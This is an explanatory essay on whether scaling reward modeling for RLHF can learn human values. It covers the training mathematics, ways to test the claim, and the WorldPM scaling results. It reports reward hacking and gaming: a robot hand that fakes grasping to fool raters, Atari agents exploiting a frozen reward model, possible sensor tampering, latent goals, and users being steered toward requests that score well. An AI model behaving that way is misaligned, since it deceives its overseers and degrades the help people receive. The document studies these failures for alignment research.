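# What evidence would show that scaling current reward modeling cannot learn human values

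## How reward models are trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response from an AI system. Developers train it on records of which of two responses people preferred. They then use the scores either to select the system's best responses or to retrain the system to produce more high-scoring ones. The retraining method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first tried it on Atari games, then applied it to text summarization and instruction following, and ChatGPT made it famous. Much of its appeal is that people can often recognize a good answer without being able to write down what makes it good, and comparing two responses only requires them to recognize the better one. Whether larger networks and more or better comparisons could make the score a faithful stand-in for human values depends on the details of how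 reward models are trained and used.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being optimized is called the policy, the field's term for whatever system produces the responses being evaluated.

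### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a user writes that a landlord is keeping the whole deposit because of scuff marks on one wall, and asks what to do. The policy produces two responses. Response A explains the difference between ordinary wear and damage, suggests asking for an itemized list of costs, and offers to draft the letter. Response B, which is twice as long and very confidently worded, recommends immediately threatening a lawsuit. A rater picks A.

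Each dataset entry contains the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$. It usually omits the rater's reason and the strength of the preference. Some teams have tried to keep the strength. Meta's Llama 2 recipe added a margin to the training loss, so that a strong preference had to produce a wider gap in scores than a weak one. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at scale.

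A reward model normally starts as a language model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which engineers replace the final next-word prediction layer with a linear layer that maps the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) to a single number. From the start, the reward model can therefore use whatever the language model already encodes about tenancy, tone and letter-writing.

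Say the untuned network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. To compare those numbers with the rater's choice, developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ can be any real number, and dividing top and bottom of that fraction by $p_i$ gives

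$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For the deposit question, the gap is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.69$, so the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 69 times in 100.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair the loss is

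$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

which comes to about 0.37 here. Had the rater picked B, the loss on the same two scores would have been about 1.17. The size of the correction varies in the same way: the push to widen the gap is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, so 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Surprises move the network most.

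This formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning alone. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. The added constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If 69 of 100 raters choose A and the rest choose B, the average loss is lowest when A scores 0.8 higher than B, so training represents the split in opinion as a modest difference in quality.

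In practice, the phrase "human preferences" loosely covers several kinds of data, and the judge is not always a person comparing two answers side by side. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for many later recipes, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, so the team averaged the loss over all pairs from a prompt to keep the reward model from overfitting. Wang and colleagues took their pairs from question-and-answer forums and treated the reply with more net votes as the chosen one, although a voter may never have read the other reply. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, a language model.

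### Two ways to use the score

Best-of-N selection is the simpler use. The policy writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the winner:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x,y_i).$$

A reward model can select among a policy's candidate responses without changing the policy's parameters, and all the extra computation happens when the policy answers. Malik and colleagues did this with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 candidate responses per prompt. Developers also use this selection to build training data, fine-tuning the policy on the chosen responses.

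Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Repeated over thousands of batches, this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, and the reward model may be unreliable on the sort of text it finds there. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference policy, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from it. For a policy $\pi$ and reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts, is

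$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The divergence is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become since the start of training, then averaging over the responses the trained policy produces. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy concentrates on text that the reference rarely produced. If A and B were the only possible responses, and training moved the policy from an even split to 90% A, the divergence would be about 0.37.

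The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. At that value, moving the policy entirely to A in the toy case raises the average score from 0.8 to 1.2 and adds a penalty of only about 0.03. The optimal policy therefore gives A almost every time, even though the reward model predicts that 31 raters in 100 would have picked B. In real training, responses run to hundreds of tokens, over which the divergence accumulates, and developers stop well short of the optimum. Optimization turns a mild preference into something close to a rule. It amplifies the reward model's mistakes just as readily, and past some point responses can get worse as the score rises, which is called overoptimization.

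The arbitrary constant in the scores does not matter in either use. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the candidates' scores. In reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the best policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues used, also subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, which removes the constant.

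A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it works in best-of-n sampling better than how well it works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of its best-of-16 selections. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the benchmark identified the poor ones but did little to separate the rest, since models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some high scorers produced clearly worse policies when the reward model and the policy were derived from different language models. It therefore seems a mistake to describe a reward model's quality without saying what the model is for.

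### What the term covers in late 2026

The network described so far, one number out and no explanation, is a scalar reward model. It has two main relatives.

Generative reward models write text before they give a judgment. In the simplest version, developers prompt an ordinary language model with a question, two responses and instructions for judging them. Other developers train a model specifically to judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways of turning the text into a numerical score, such as using the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes", or sampling several written judgments and taking a majority vote.

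A recent branch of this work has the model write a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt at hand, and judge the response against each one. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a version that turns the rubric into a score by a weighted average:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. For the deposit question the criteria might be explaining wear and damage (weight 3), giving a concrete next step (weight 2) and brevity (weight 1). A response that manages the first two but rambles gets 5/6, or about 0.83.

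A written rubric need not explain the verdict it accompanies. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took a rubric-writing model and trained it further with a reward for naming the right winner. Accuracy on the final preference rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. Their own method, which adds guidance from reference rubrics and a second, frozen model that judges each criterion without seeing the overall verdict, reached 76.68% and 65.75% respectively. The criterion accuracies are somewhat noisy because their reference answers came from human feedback that another language model had reorganized. The method is still reward modeling in the ordinary sense, since it started from about 109,000 preference pairs and a recorded preference still decides whether the final verdict counts as correct.

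Nobody has settled whether generative reward models, which write before scoring, are more accurate than scalar ones. Lambert reports that generative models tend to trail scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks, while Liu and colleagues find that on some reasoning tasks they usually beat scalar models built from the same language model. The choice of benchmark explains at least part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues compare a scalar model with 27 billion parameters to their generative model with 8 billion. The scalar model does better on RewardBench, a general test, scoring 93.8% to the generative model's 87.2%. The generative model does better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a response's style skews a reward model's scores, with 75.7% to the scalar model's 67.3%.

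The other relative has no separate reward model at all. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the policy on the preference pairs directly. It rests on a fact about the KL-penalized objective above: the policy that maximizes it satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Any policy can therefore double as a reward model, whose score for a response is $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable that response has become. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and $c(x)$ cancels, since only differences count. What remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities. The reward is implicit, but the comparisons and the assumption about how people choose are the same as before, so a limit that comes from either of those will apply to DPO too.

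Rewards from a checker are a different thing. A checker is a program that runs unit tests on a piece of code, or compares a final answer in mathematics with the known solution, and pays out accordingly. It involves no learned model of what anyone prefers. A policy that becomes excellent at programming this way is evidence about training against tests, and says little about whether scores learned from judgments can capture values. (A network trained to *predict* whether a solution is correct sits in between: it is learned, and it can be wrong in the ways learned models are, but its labels usually record correctness and not preference.)

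The effects of reward models and checkers are hard to separate in finished products. According to *Where and What to Reward* (2026), developers now use RLHF mainly for open-ended conversation, where there is often no correct answer to check, and production pipelines often combine it with checkers. The same study trained policies with a single recipe, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Policies trained on chat prompts scored by a reward model did nearly as well on mathematics and code as those trained on mathematics with a checker. So even on a checkable task, it takes a controlled comparison to tell which kind of reward produced a gain.

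### What can be scaled

"Scaling" reward modeling can mean at least five things, and published experiments rarely change only one of them.

- The number of parameters. Wang and colleagues trained models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Size is not everything, even here: in the experiments of Malik and colleagues, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed their 70-billion-parameter ones on mathematics, apparently because the underlying Qwen model was already good at it.
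- The number of comparisons. The forum data of Wang and colleagues ran to about 15 million pairs, far more than the tens or hundreds of thousands in most curated sets.
- The quality of the labels, meaning how carefully and knowledgeably someone judged each pair. With 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, Wang and colleagues got 84.4% on RewardBench from Stack Exchange, 77.0% from Reddit and 69.0% from Quora. The forums differ in subject matter as well as in the care their voters take, so the gap is not purely one of label quality.
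- The variety of prompts. Malik and colleagues compared their 270,000 GPT-4o-judged pairs with a curated set of 80,000. The larger set helped more with factual accuracy, the smaller one with safety and staying on topic, and training on both gave the best average for every underlying model on which they tried all three options.
- The computation spent on each judgment. A scalar model reads the response once and stops. A generative one can reason at greater length, or judge the same pair many times and vote.

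Using more compute for each judgment has become a serious option only with generative reward models. A small model that reasons at length may use as much compute per judgment as a large one that gives a score immediately, so a fair test of scaling can no longer measure scale by parameter count alone.

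## What the claim predicts and what could refute it

Saying that a reward model has learned human values could mean several things. The model might predict which response a hurried rater will pick, or what the same rater would conclude after checking the facts. Or its scores might be good enough that a developer could train a powerful system to maximize them and not regret it. The sufficiency claim is that scaling current reward modeling is enough to learn human values well enough to optimize for them. This claim requires all three, but people often offer evidence for the first, which is the easiest, as if it covered the other two.

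### Three strengths of the claim

Let $v(x,y)$ stand for the worth of response $y$ to prompt $x$ by considered judgment, meaning what a person would conclude with the relevant facts, enough time and enough help. Nobody can observe $v$ directly, so experiments need stand-ins, such as experts with a generous time limit. With $r$ for the reward model's score, the claim comes in three strengths:

- The label claim: with enough scale, $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ matches how often raters pick $y_1$ over $y_2$.
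- The judgment claim: $r$ ranks responses in the same order as $v$, on the sorts of prompts and responses that people actually meet.
- The optimization claim: developers can train a policy hard against $r$ without lowering the average of $v$ over its responses.

An example from robotics separates the label claim from the other two. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an attempt to teach a robotic hand to grasp an object. The raters watched two-dimensional renderings, and the hand learned to move between their viewpoint and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. A reward model could predict those raters' choices perfectly, so the label claim would hold. The judgment claim fails because anyone who saw the scene from the side would reverse the verdict. The optimization claim also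 fails, because further training only makes the hand more reliable at appearing to grasp the object without doing so.

The judgment claim can also be approximately true while the optimization claim is false. Suppose a reward model is right about 999 responses in 1,000 and gives the remaining one an absurdly high score. It would do very well on a test set. But if we pick the highest-scoring of 16 samples, we get the bad response about 1.6% of the time, and with 1,000 samples this rises to about 63%. Accuracy is an average over ordinary responses, whereas optimization selects the rare ones that the model overrates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) shows a real case from Atari games. Experimenters froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score on the frozen model kept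 rising while its game score collapsed.

One reason for this gap is that a network can predict choices without learning the reasons for them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this among the limitations of current approaches, which often learn correlates of people's feedback instead of its causes. These correlates are good enough until a policy trained against the reward model learns to produce them.

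### Three explanations for a bad result

A reward model may do badly because the scale was too small, the labels or tests were bad, or the method has a limit. The robotic hand is weak evidence against the method, because adding a second camera improves the labels without changing the network or the loss. Casper and colleagues class missing information as a tractable problem because developers can show raters everything the policy observes.

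That remedy may stop working. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raises the concern that a system could plan by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show, then pick the actions whose predicted results look good to people, including some that tamper with the cameras. Another camera would help only if the system could not tamper with it too. Once no label that anyone can obtain separates the good outcome from the faked one, bad labels become a limit on every method that learns from judgments of what raters see.

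So whether a failure comes from bad labels or from a limit of the method depends on which repairs are available. Casper and colleagues give a numerical example. Raters always recognize option A as worth 1. They recognize option B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merit and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, even though the raters' own flawed valuations of B average 4. A Bradley–Terry reward model will learn a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ in A's favor, and more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. As with the deposit question, optimization can then turn that gap into a policy that picks A almost every time.

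More attentive raters would fix this, so it is a labeling problem. Asking the same inattentive raters for numerical ratings would also fix it, because B's average rating is higher than A's, so it is also a limit of comparisons. (Casper and colleagues note that people calibrate numerical ratings poorly and disagree about them more.) Neither fix involves scaling in the sense of adding parameters or data.

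An experimenter can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts for four kinds of bad result. In the last row, "disagreement" means disagreement between the reward model and considered judgment.

| Observation | If the scale is too small | If the labels or tests are bad | If the method has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches a plateau | It rises again when developers add whichever ingredient was scarce: parameters, comparisons or variety of prompts | It stops near the rate at which raters agree with one another; relabeling the test set carefully raises it with no retraining | It stays flat below the noise ceiling after both scaling and relabeling |
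| Accuracy does not transfer to a new domain | The gap narrows with scale, even in domains absent from training | The gap closes when equally competent raters judge both domains under the same instructions | Labels from the new domain fix that domain, and the next one shows the same gap |
| A policy exploits the score | Larger reward models withstand more optimization, and the gain keeps pace with stronger policies | Raters approve of the exploit too, and better-informed raters do not; their labels remove it | Fresh exploits appear after each round of correct labels, at about the same amount of optimization |
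| Disagreement grows with difficulty | At any fixed difficulty, it shrinks as the reward model grows | It tracks the raters' own errors, and shrinks when they get time, tools or assistance | It remains when the reward model trains on the best labels anyone can produce |

The noise ceiling in the first row is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on a test, given how much the test's raters disagree. Without an estimate of this ceiling, a plateau at 75% accuracy is almost impossible to interpret.

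Most of the last column describes what remains after other repairs have failed. We can therefore diagnose a limit of the method only by elimination, and there is always some repair that nobody has tried. Two kinds of positive evidence would be stronger. The first would be a different method that learns from the same judgments at the same cost and performs better. The second would be a larger reward model that predicts raters' choices better but considered judgment no better, because it has only improved at predicting raters' mistakes. That pattern would show that scaling strengthens the label claim but not the judgment claim, though it would take better labels to find out whether the raters or the method caused the problem.

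Bad behavior by a policy does not always mean that its reward model failed. Casper and colleagues point out that a policy can do badly in deployment even if every reward it received in training was correct, since it may have learned a goal that merely coincided with the right one during training. In principle, researchers can check by having the reward model score the bad behavior. A high score means the reward model is at fault, and a low score means the fault is in the policy or its training. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, suspect that RLHF may be insufficient in the long run because of this second kind of fault. They expect that capable agents may keep latent goals, so that better reward modeling does not change how they act under real pressure, and they propose outside monitoring and sanctions. If they are right, even a perfect reward model might not produce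 a safe agent, but that would not show that reward models cannot learn values.

### What runs, curves and theorems can support

According to the sufficiency claim, there is some scale at which the results of reward modeling hold up under considered judgment, for any amount of optimization developers will apply. Refuting it requires showing that at every scale, some amount of optimization they will apply produces results that don't hold up. A failed run rules out the scale it used but not larger ones, and a successful run shows only that the results hold up under the amount of optimization it applied.

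Researchers do claim more than such results support. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking, in which a policy collects reward by a route nobody intended, still occurred at a rate of 11.9% in the most favorable condition with a 32-billion-parameter model. The paper cites this as confirmation that scaling "mitigates but does not eliminate" the problem. The result supports only the narrower claim that scaling had not eliminated hacking by 32 billion parameters. The experiment also compares reward designs, so it is only indirect evidence about scores learned from human judgments.

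A curve through several runs carries more information than a single run, but less than one might hope. Take two made-up laws for how a reward model's error $E$ falls as the number of comparisons grows to $n$ times its starting amount:

$$E_1(n) = 0.10 + 0.20\,n^{-0.2}, \qquad E_2(n) = 0.30\,n^{-0.111}.$$

Under $E_1$ the error never drops below 10%, while under $E_2$ it approaches zero. Yet from $n=1$ to $n=100$ both curves fall from 30% to about 18%, and they differ by at most about 0.6 percentage points. A test of 2,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.9 points in that range, so it could easily fail to tell them apart. The curves diverge mostly beyond the range the experiment covered, reaching 11.3% and 6.5% at a million times the starting data.

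A slope does support a claim about cost. Under $E_2$, halving the error takes roughly 500 times as many comparisons. If each comparison costs a few dollars of an expert's time, scaling may be impractical unless someone finds a recipe with a better exponent. A fitted error floor supports a stronger but narrower claim, that this family of models is approaching a particular error on this test with labels from these raters. The floor may just be the raters' disagreement. The same caution applies to the scaling experiments of Wang and colleagues.

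Only a theorem can support the claim that scaling current reward modeling will never learn human values, and only where the theorem's assumptions hold. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that binary preferences without additional context cannot identify a mixture of different people's reward functions. Scaling cannot overcome this limit. But the proof no longer applies if a developer records which rater made each choice, because that record provides additional context.

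Leike and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a suitable reward function exists. They consider the set of all histories of behavior that avoid the problems they worry about. If that set is not empty, some reward function gives reward exactly when an agent's history belongs to it, and an optimal agent will then behave acceptably. They add that unlimited data "from the right distribution" and enough model capacity would suffice to learn the correct reward function, if only as a giant lookup table. This rules out the claim that no reward function could work, but Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether a real network could learn one from labels that people can actually give. At the other extreme, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 argument by Arvan that reliably aligning language models with human values is provably impossible. A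 result that general would apply to every alignment method, so it would not be evidence against reward modeling in particular.

No experiment can establish "never" or "always", so it is useful to replace both words with numbers before the results come in. This means specifying a budget, a procedure for obtaining considered judgments, an amount of optimization and a tolerable rate of harm. A low rate of harm can take many trials to verify. To be 95% confident that a policy does serious harm in fewer than 1 response in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and the result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested.

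If the threshold for success is chosen after the results are known, both sides can claim the results support them. If accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, a defender can point to the improvement and a critic to the remaining errors. Published standards already differ considerably. Leike and colleagues aim for enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones. Someone worried about systems that make better decisions than any expert will want a much higher standard, and could accept every result that meets the first one without changing their mind.

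"Current" also needs a definition. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of the present era, used by all the leading laboratories, and the improvements it discusses all build on RLHF. When such an improvement works, defenders and critics can disagree about whether it is reward modeling done properly or a replacement for it. A workable definition of current reward modeling is any method in which a network learns to predict recorded judgments and developers use its scores to select or train a policy. This includes generative models that write a rubric before scoring, but excludes programs that run tests.

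It is hard to decide whether giving raters an assistant counts as scaling current reward modeling. It seems best to count it as an improvement in labels, provided that the process still ends in a judgment for the network to predict. A stricter definition would leave little to argue about, since Leike and colleagues themselves write that reward modeling with unaided humans cannot solve tasks such as judging machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. They propose using agents trained on simpler evaluation tasks to help people judge harder ones, and they leave open whether errors accumulate from one round to the next.

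### Where the published positions differ

Leike and colleagues, most of whom were then at DeepMind, base their optimism about reward modeling on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, given that most people manage to learn each other's and that neural networks are good at fuzzy concepts. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They present the program as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales, warn that success is not guaranteed, and set aside whose preferences should count. They think reward gaming, where an agent exploits errors in the reward function, can be solved in principle by improving the reward model, but is possibly the approach's greatest weakness in practice.

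They also suggest that agents which have learned to be effective at a broad range of real tasks may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, so people would need to give less feedback to point them at the right reward. Someone could now test this by checking whether the number of comparisons needed to teach a given standard falls as the underlying language model improves.

Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* most directly challenges the step from labels to considered judgment. Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper that popularized RLHF, assumes unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to extract any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he regards even this problem as wide open. A perfect predictor of behavior can only imitate the person, including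 their mistakes. To do better, a system needs a model of which parts of the behavior are mistakes. More accurate prediction doesn't supply that model, because mistaken and sincere choices are equally good data for a predictor. He thinks the approach works in narrow domains such as driving somewhere, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is about right, but probably not in designing a city.

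Reward modeling partly avoids this problem because it learns from evaluations. A rater who could never do a backflip can recognize one, so a policy trained on that rater's evaluations can surpass the rater. But the same problem applies to the evaluations, since the network still needs some way to tell sound ones from mistaken ones. Christiano's argument seems strongest where raters are systematically wrong and nobody is available to correct them.

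Casper and colleagues cover the most ground. They list 23 problems with RLHF and call 10 of them fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They say this distinction is not sharp, and in an appendix they describe three of the ten as marginal. They attribute another, that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, to alignment in general. Two more are trade-offs between the cost of feedback and its quality or richness. Another, the tendency of optimal agents to seek power, would also arise with rewards from other sources. The remaining three bear directly on the sufficiency claim: people cannot evaluate very difficult work, people can be misled, and strong optimization exploits an imperfect score. They call the last of these fundamental because reward hacking "will always be a possibility", but it could always be possible and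 still be rare enough to tolerate.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to using a preference score to represent values at all. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and sometimes they have no fixed rate for trading one thing they care about against another, which a single score requires. The critique covers both RLHF and DPO, but the paper accepts learned rewards in narrow contexts such as travel planning or mathematics homework, where people are willing to make such trades. It predicts that reward models trained on raters' judgments of how well a response answers a particular request are unlikely to generalize beyond that context.

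Giving the reward model the context as an input does not fully solve this. If a system maximizes the sum $\sum_t R(s_t,c_t)$ over a long interaction, where $s_t$ is the situation and $c_t$ the user's current request, it gains by steering the user toward requests that earn higher reward. An assistant might nudge people into asking for things that are easy to do well. The policy can't do this when it is trained on one prompt at a time, because it doesn't influence which prompt comes next. The effect would require training over whole conversations, and an experimenter could look for it there.

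In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is more optimistic about generalization. He agrees that statistical learning from past behavior must fail for unprecedented outcomes. But people often predict one another's values in new situations, because most values serve other values. For example, he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. Suppose that catching the flu is worth −10 to someone and that vaccination cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. Vaccination is then worth $-1-(-3)=2$, but it would be worth nothing if the flu disappeared. A bare utility function contains the 2 but not the reason for it. He proposes a model that represents those reasons explicitly.

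It is less clear whether current reward models need that remedy, since they start from language models trained on a lot of text about vaccines and scorpions. A fair test would change a fact in the prompt, such as whether the flu still exists, and check whether the score changes accordingly.

Some objections are about what a reward model ought to learn, so no result of this kind, including a better accuracy curve, would answer them. The 2026 workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* argues that AI should not be aligned to aggregated human preferences, because even coherent, legitimate preferences frequently drive societies toward dysfunction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want an assistant to follow the norms of its role, which the people affected would negotiate, rather than any individual's preferences.

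*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues partly on the same basis, criticizing RLHF and related methods for assuming a single objective whose authority stays fixed over time. Researchers could measure a consequence of this criticism by asking the same raters to compare the same pairs of responses a year later, with more information. Where the raters now reject their earlier choices, a reward model that still predicts the old labels is no longer accurate on the judgments that matter.

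## Whether accuracy stops rising with more data and larger models

The label claim is the easiest of the three claims to test, because the test needs only comparisons that the reward model wasn't trained on. If scaling is enough to predict raters' choices, the model's error on these comparisons should keep falling until the only error left comes from raters disagreeing with one another. Experiments with up to 40 million comparisons and networks of up to 72 billion parameters have found both falling and flat error curves, sometimes in a single training run.

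### Fitting a curve with a floor

The experimenter fixes a test set, trains one network on successively larger samples of the comparisons, and repeats the series with networks of other sizes. For each size, the usual formula to fit is

$$E(M) = E_\infty + A\,M^{-a},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $E(M)$ is the share of test pairs on which the reward model picks the wrong response, and $E_\infty$ is the error floor. The other two constants set how much error more data can remove, and how quickly.

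Take an invented case. The error is 36% after 10,000 comparisons, 33% after 100,000 and 31.5% after a million. The first tenfold increase removed 3 points and the second removed 1.5. If every further tenfold increase removes half as much as the one before, the improvements still to come add up to 1.5 points, and the floor is 30%. (The constants are $A = 0.96$ and $a \approx 0.30$.)

The first two results alone fit a straight line against $\log M$ equally well, with error falling by 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in comparisons. That line predicts 30% error at a million comparisons and 27% at ten million. It cannot hold forever, since it reaches zero error at $10^{16}$ comparisons, but it could hold for as long as anyone can pay for more data.

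At a million comparisons, the two accounts' predictions differ by 1.5 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 7,500 test pairs. That figure is optimistic because it treats the line's prediction of 30% as exact, when it comes from two measured errors. Accounting for the uncertainty in those measurements raises the requirement to about 46,000 pairs per scale if each scale uses fresh test pairs. Using the same test pairs at every scale lowers it again, because related models tend to fail on the same pairs and much of the noise cancels. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, about 9,300 pairs are enough.

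Locating the floor is much harder than showing that the curve bends. With 7,500 pairs, each measured error has a standard error of about half a percentage point. If the third measurement had been 32% instead of 31.5%, the fitted floor would be 31.5%. A measurement of 31% would put the floor at 27%, and 30.5% would put it at 18%. A fitted floor is nearly useless without an interval around it. A better check is to predict the error of the largest run before training it.

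Varying data and model size separately matters because a plateau in one can come from a shortage of the other. A common extension adds a term for the number of parameters $N$:

$$E(M,N) = E_\infty + A\,M^{-a} + B\,N^{-b}.$$

Suppose 10 of the 30 points in the example come from the last term. With this network, no amount of data will bring the error below 30%, but larger networks could bring it toward 20%.

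Many studies plot the Bradley–Terry loss on the test set instead of the error rate, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the deposit example, the best score gap, 0.8, gives an average loss of about 0.62. A reward model that widens the gap to 3 still scores A higher, so its accuracy stays the same, but its loss rises to about 0.98. A rising loss curve may therefore reflect overconfidence rather than more mistakes.

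### WorldPM's flat curves

WorldPM probably has the fullest published set of such curves. Wang and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from the Stack Exchange forums, using each pair once. They measured the loss on 12 test sets in three groups. In the adversarial group, the rejected response contains planted factual errors, or reads well but is off-topic or incomplete. The objective group covers programming, mathematics, science and instruction following, with known right answers. The subjective group records the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators, or GPT-4 working from guidelines.

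| Test group | 1.5B parameters | 7B parameters | 72B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 tests) | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law |
| Objective (6 tests) | No improvement on any test | Weak improvement on two tests, rising loss on some harder ones | Loss falls on all six |
| Subjective (3 tests) | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data |

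The middle row shows the risk of extrapolating from small models. On GPQA, a harder test made up of graduate-level science questions, the 72B model improved steadily as it trained on more pairs, while the 7B model's loss rose. A researcher who stopped at 7 billion parameters would have concluded that forum votes cannot teach a network to recognize correct science answers. The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly at around 12.6 million pairs, which Wang and colleagues call a "moment of epiphany". This happened in one run and may not happen in another, but the smooth formula above does not account for such a drop.

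On the subjective tests, the loss levelled off quickly or rose, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B one. A critic of scaling would want to cite this result.

Wang and colleagues attribute it mainly to style. Their models rely on surface features such as length and formatting early in training, and less so later. At first, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs in which the longer response had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. As the reward model stops favoring length, it loses points on any test whose raters favor length.

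To check this, they fitted the test labels using the reward model's score gap and four style differences: length, and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. This gives every model full credit for style, so none gains an advantage from having learned it. The adjustment hardly changed the results on the trained annotators' labels. It changed them a lot on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the change increased with more data and larger models. After the adjustment, the 72B model did beat the 7B model, except on GPT-4's labels, where it stayed slightly behind.

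More data still did not help, so style explains much of why the larger model looked no better but little of why millions of extra pairs made no difference. Overconfidence can't fully explain the lack of improvement from more data either, because the adjustment also rescales the scores to fit the test as well as possible. Wang and colleagues call this an open question, but they suspect that forum votes also conflict with the test raters' tastes in dimensions they did not measure.

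Another of their experiments supports the idea of a conflict. For each prompt in two benchmarks, 7B and 72B reward models at various points in training chose one of 256 responses from the same policy, and another language model judged the choices. On Alpaca Eval, the 72B model's choices were best after only 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, they kept improving until 10 million. The point at which more training data stopped helping therefore differed by a factor of more than 15. This seems to be largely because Arena Hard's instructions tell the judge to look for concise answers, while Alpaca Eval's only tell it to pick the output people would prefer.

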